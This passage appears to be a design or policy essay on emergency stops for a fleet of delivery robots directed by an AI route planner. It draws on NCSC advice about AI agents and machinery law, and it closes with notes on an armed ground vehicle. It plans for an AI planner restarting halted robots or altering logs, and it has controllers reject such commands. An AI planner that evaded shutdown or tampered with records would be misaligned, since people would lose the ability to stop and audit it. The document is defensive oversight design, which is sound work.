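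Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace. The NCSC advises that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Gulf News adds that this may mean restricting network access and cutting the agent's link to the computers that run its model, as well as stopping its program.

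The fleet button should therefore halt the robots, block the planner's messages to them and cancel the waiting routes. If it only halted the robots, they might set off on old instructions as soon as someone restarted them.

The planner may pause a robot but should never restart one. The company could write this rule into the planner's instructions, but DIGIT reports that the NCSC warns against relying on prompts alone, so the robots' controllers should reject any restart command from the planner.

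Perez would require each company that controls a stopping point to maintain the ability to use it, and all of them to agree on an interruption plan before deployment. Until a law requires this, the delivery company can put it in its contracts, because goodwill may not be enough. Businesses formed a coalition against the Conficker computer worm from 2008, but one participant recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

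The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to tell whose agent they are dealing with. For a robot, that means printing an ID number and an emergency phone number on every side.

### Conditions for restarting

Under the Machinery Regulation, an operator must be able to check that nobody is in danger before starting a machine, or the machine must prevent a start while anyone is in danger. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, and people must have time to get away or prevent the start. Starting a robot on a pavement should require more than this minimum. The operator checks every camera, including the one facing the wheels, and asks anyone nearby whether they are clear. The robot then beeps for five seconds, during which its red button still works. If mud covers a camera and nobody answers, staff have to go and look.

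Before restarting a fleet after a halt, the supervisor and an operator should know the cause, or at least have ruled out a fault common to all the robots. They restart five robots, then 50, then the rest, waiting ten minutes between groups. After a software fault, the maker must first state in writing what it has corrected, but the company decides whether to restart because it is responsible for what the robots do on the street. After an injury, the robot stays out of service until investigators have copied its recordings.

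Those recordings should be stored on a computer that the route planner can't alter. The Machinery Regulation requires logs of safety-related decisions to be kept for one year, and logs of software interventions and safety software versions for five. But these logs exist only to show a national authority that the machine complies, so the company should keep its own incident records for injured people and their lawyers.

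### Misuse and absence

The company should penalise deliberate misuse without making honest people afraid of the button. The label should read "Press if someone may be hurt", with no mention of fines. Operators can use the loudspeaker to ask a prankster to stop, and the company can give the police footage of anyone who keeps doing it. Staff who halt the fleet in good faith should face no discipline, even if they were wrong. Restarting a robot without the checks is a more serious offence, because it can injure someone.

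The company also has to plan for breaks, illness and missed calls. Suppose the supervisor and a deputy are each out of reach 10% of the time. If their absences are independent, both are away 1% of the time, or six minutes in a ten-hour day. But a fire alarm in the control room would send both outside together. A second wired fleet button at the assembly point covers that case. If nobody is left to supervise, the robots must park.

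### Drills and measures

Staff can test the buttons on ten robots each weekday, which covers all 200 in four weeks. Every three months, the supervisor should halt and restart the real fleet at a quiet hour, because an unpractised restart is likely to go wrong under pressure. Another drill can begin with an announcement that someone has stolen a supervisor's password. A colleague should also test site workers without warning, by pointing at a moving robot and asking them to stop it.

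The targets below are starting points, which the company should adjust after a few months.

| Measure | Sample target | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time from hazard to halt | Half within 5 seconds, 95% within 15 | Footage of incidents and drills |
| Wrongful stops per 1,000 operating hours | Fewer than 2 | Operators' records, with a sample rechecked by someone else |
| Staff who can find the stop within 10 seconds | 95% | Unannounced tests |
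| Robots that obey a fleet halt | All 200 within 10 seconds, or 30 if crossing a road | Quarterly drill |
| Button presses that an operator answers within 30 seconds | 95% | Control room log |

If each robot works ten hours a day, the fleet runs for 14,000 hours a week. Two wrongful stops per 1,000 hours would mean 28 a week, which together would use up about $21 of robot time and an hour of operators' attention. That loss is small enough that the company shouldn't try to eliminate wrongful stops. A sudden fall in their number may be a bad sign, because people may also have stopped pressing the button in emergencies.

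If 19 of 20 workers tested find the stop, the share who would find it in a large workforce could still be as low as about 75%. Real hazards will be even rarer than tests, so most timing data will come from drills, where people expect less danger and may react differently. The company should also count every robot that blocks a pavement for more than two minutes, including those that later drive on by themselves. California's reports on robotaxis leave out stoppages that end this way.

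### Changes for an armed ground vehicle

An army that puts a gun on a similar vehicle can't rely on the same rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machinery built specially for military or police use, and ISO 3691-4 doesn't cover the added hazards of military operation, according to GlobalSpec's *Industrial trucks* (2023).

The army should separate the power to stop the gun from the power to stop the vehicle, because a vehicle that halts in the open may be destroyed, while one whose gun has stopped firing can still drive away. Any soldier in the unit could have a signed handset that stops the gun, since the soldier nearest the target may be the one who sees a civilian. Only the operator or commander should be able to halt the vehicle by radio or let the gun fire again. However, a mistaken ceasefire can expose soldiers who depend on the gun for cover.

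The public red button has to be disabled in combat, because an enemy could walk up and press it. It should work in the depot and on training grounds, and the crew should switch it off only when they leave for a mission. With the button off, someone trapped under the vehicle needs a soldier with a handset that can halt the vehicle at close range, so medics should carry handsets too.

Treating silence as consent also becomes dangerous, because an enemy could halt every vehicle by jamming the control room's reply to the maker's alert. The maker should be able to warn the commander but not stop anything. If a vehicle loses its link, its gun should stop at once, while the vehicle drives to a place the commander chose beforehand.

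The 24-hour waits must also be removed. A crew about to lose the vehicle may have minutes to permanently disable its gun and electronics, so two crew members should be able to do so without waiting. If the enemy captures a handset, the commander must be able to cancel it immediately, even though that takes away someone's power to stop the vehicle.
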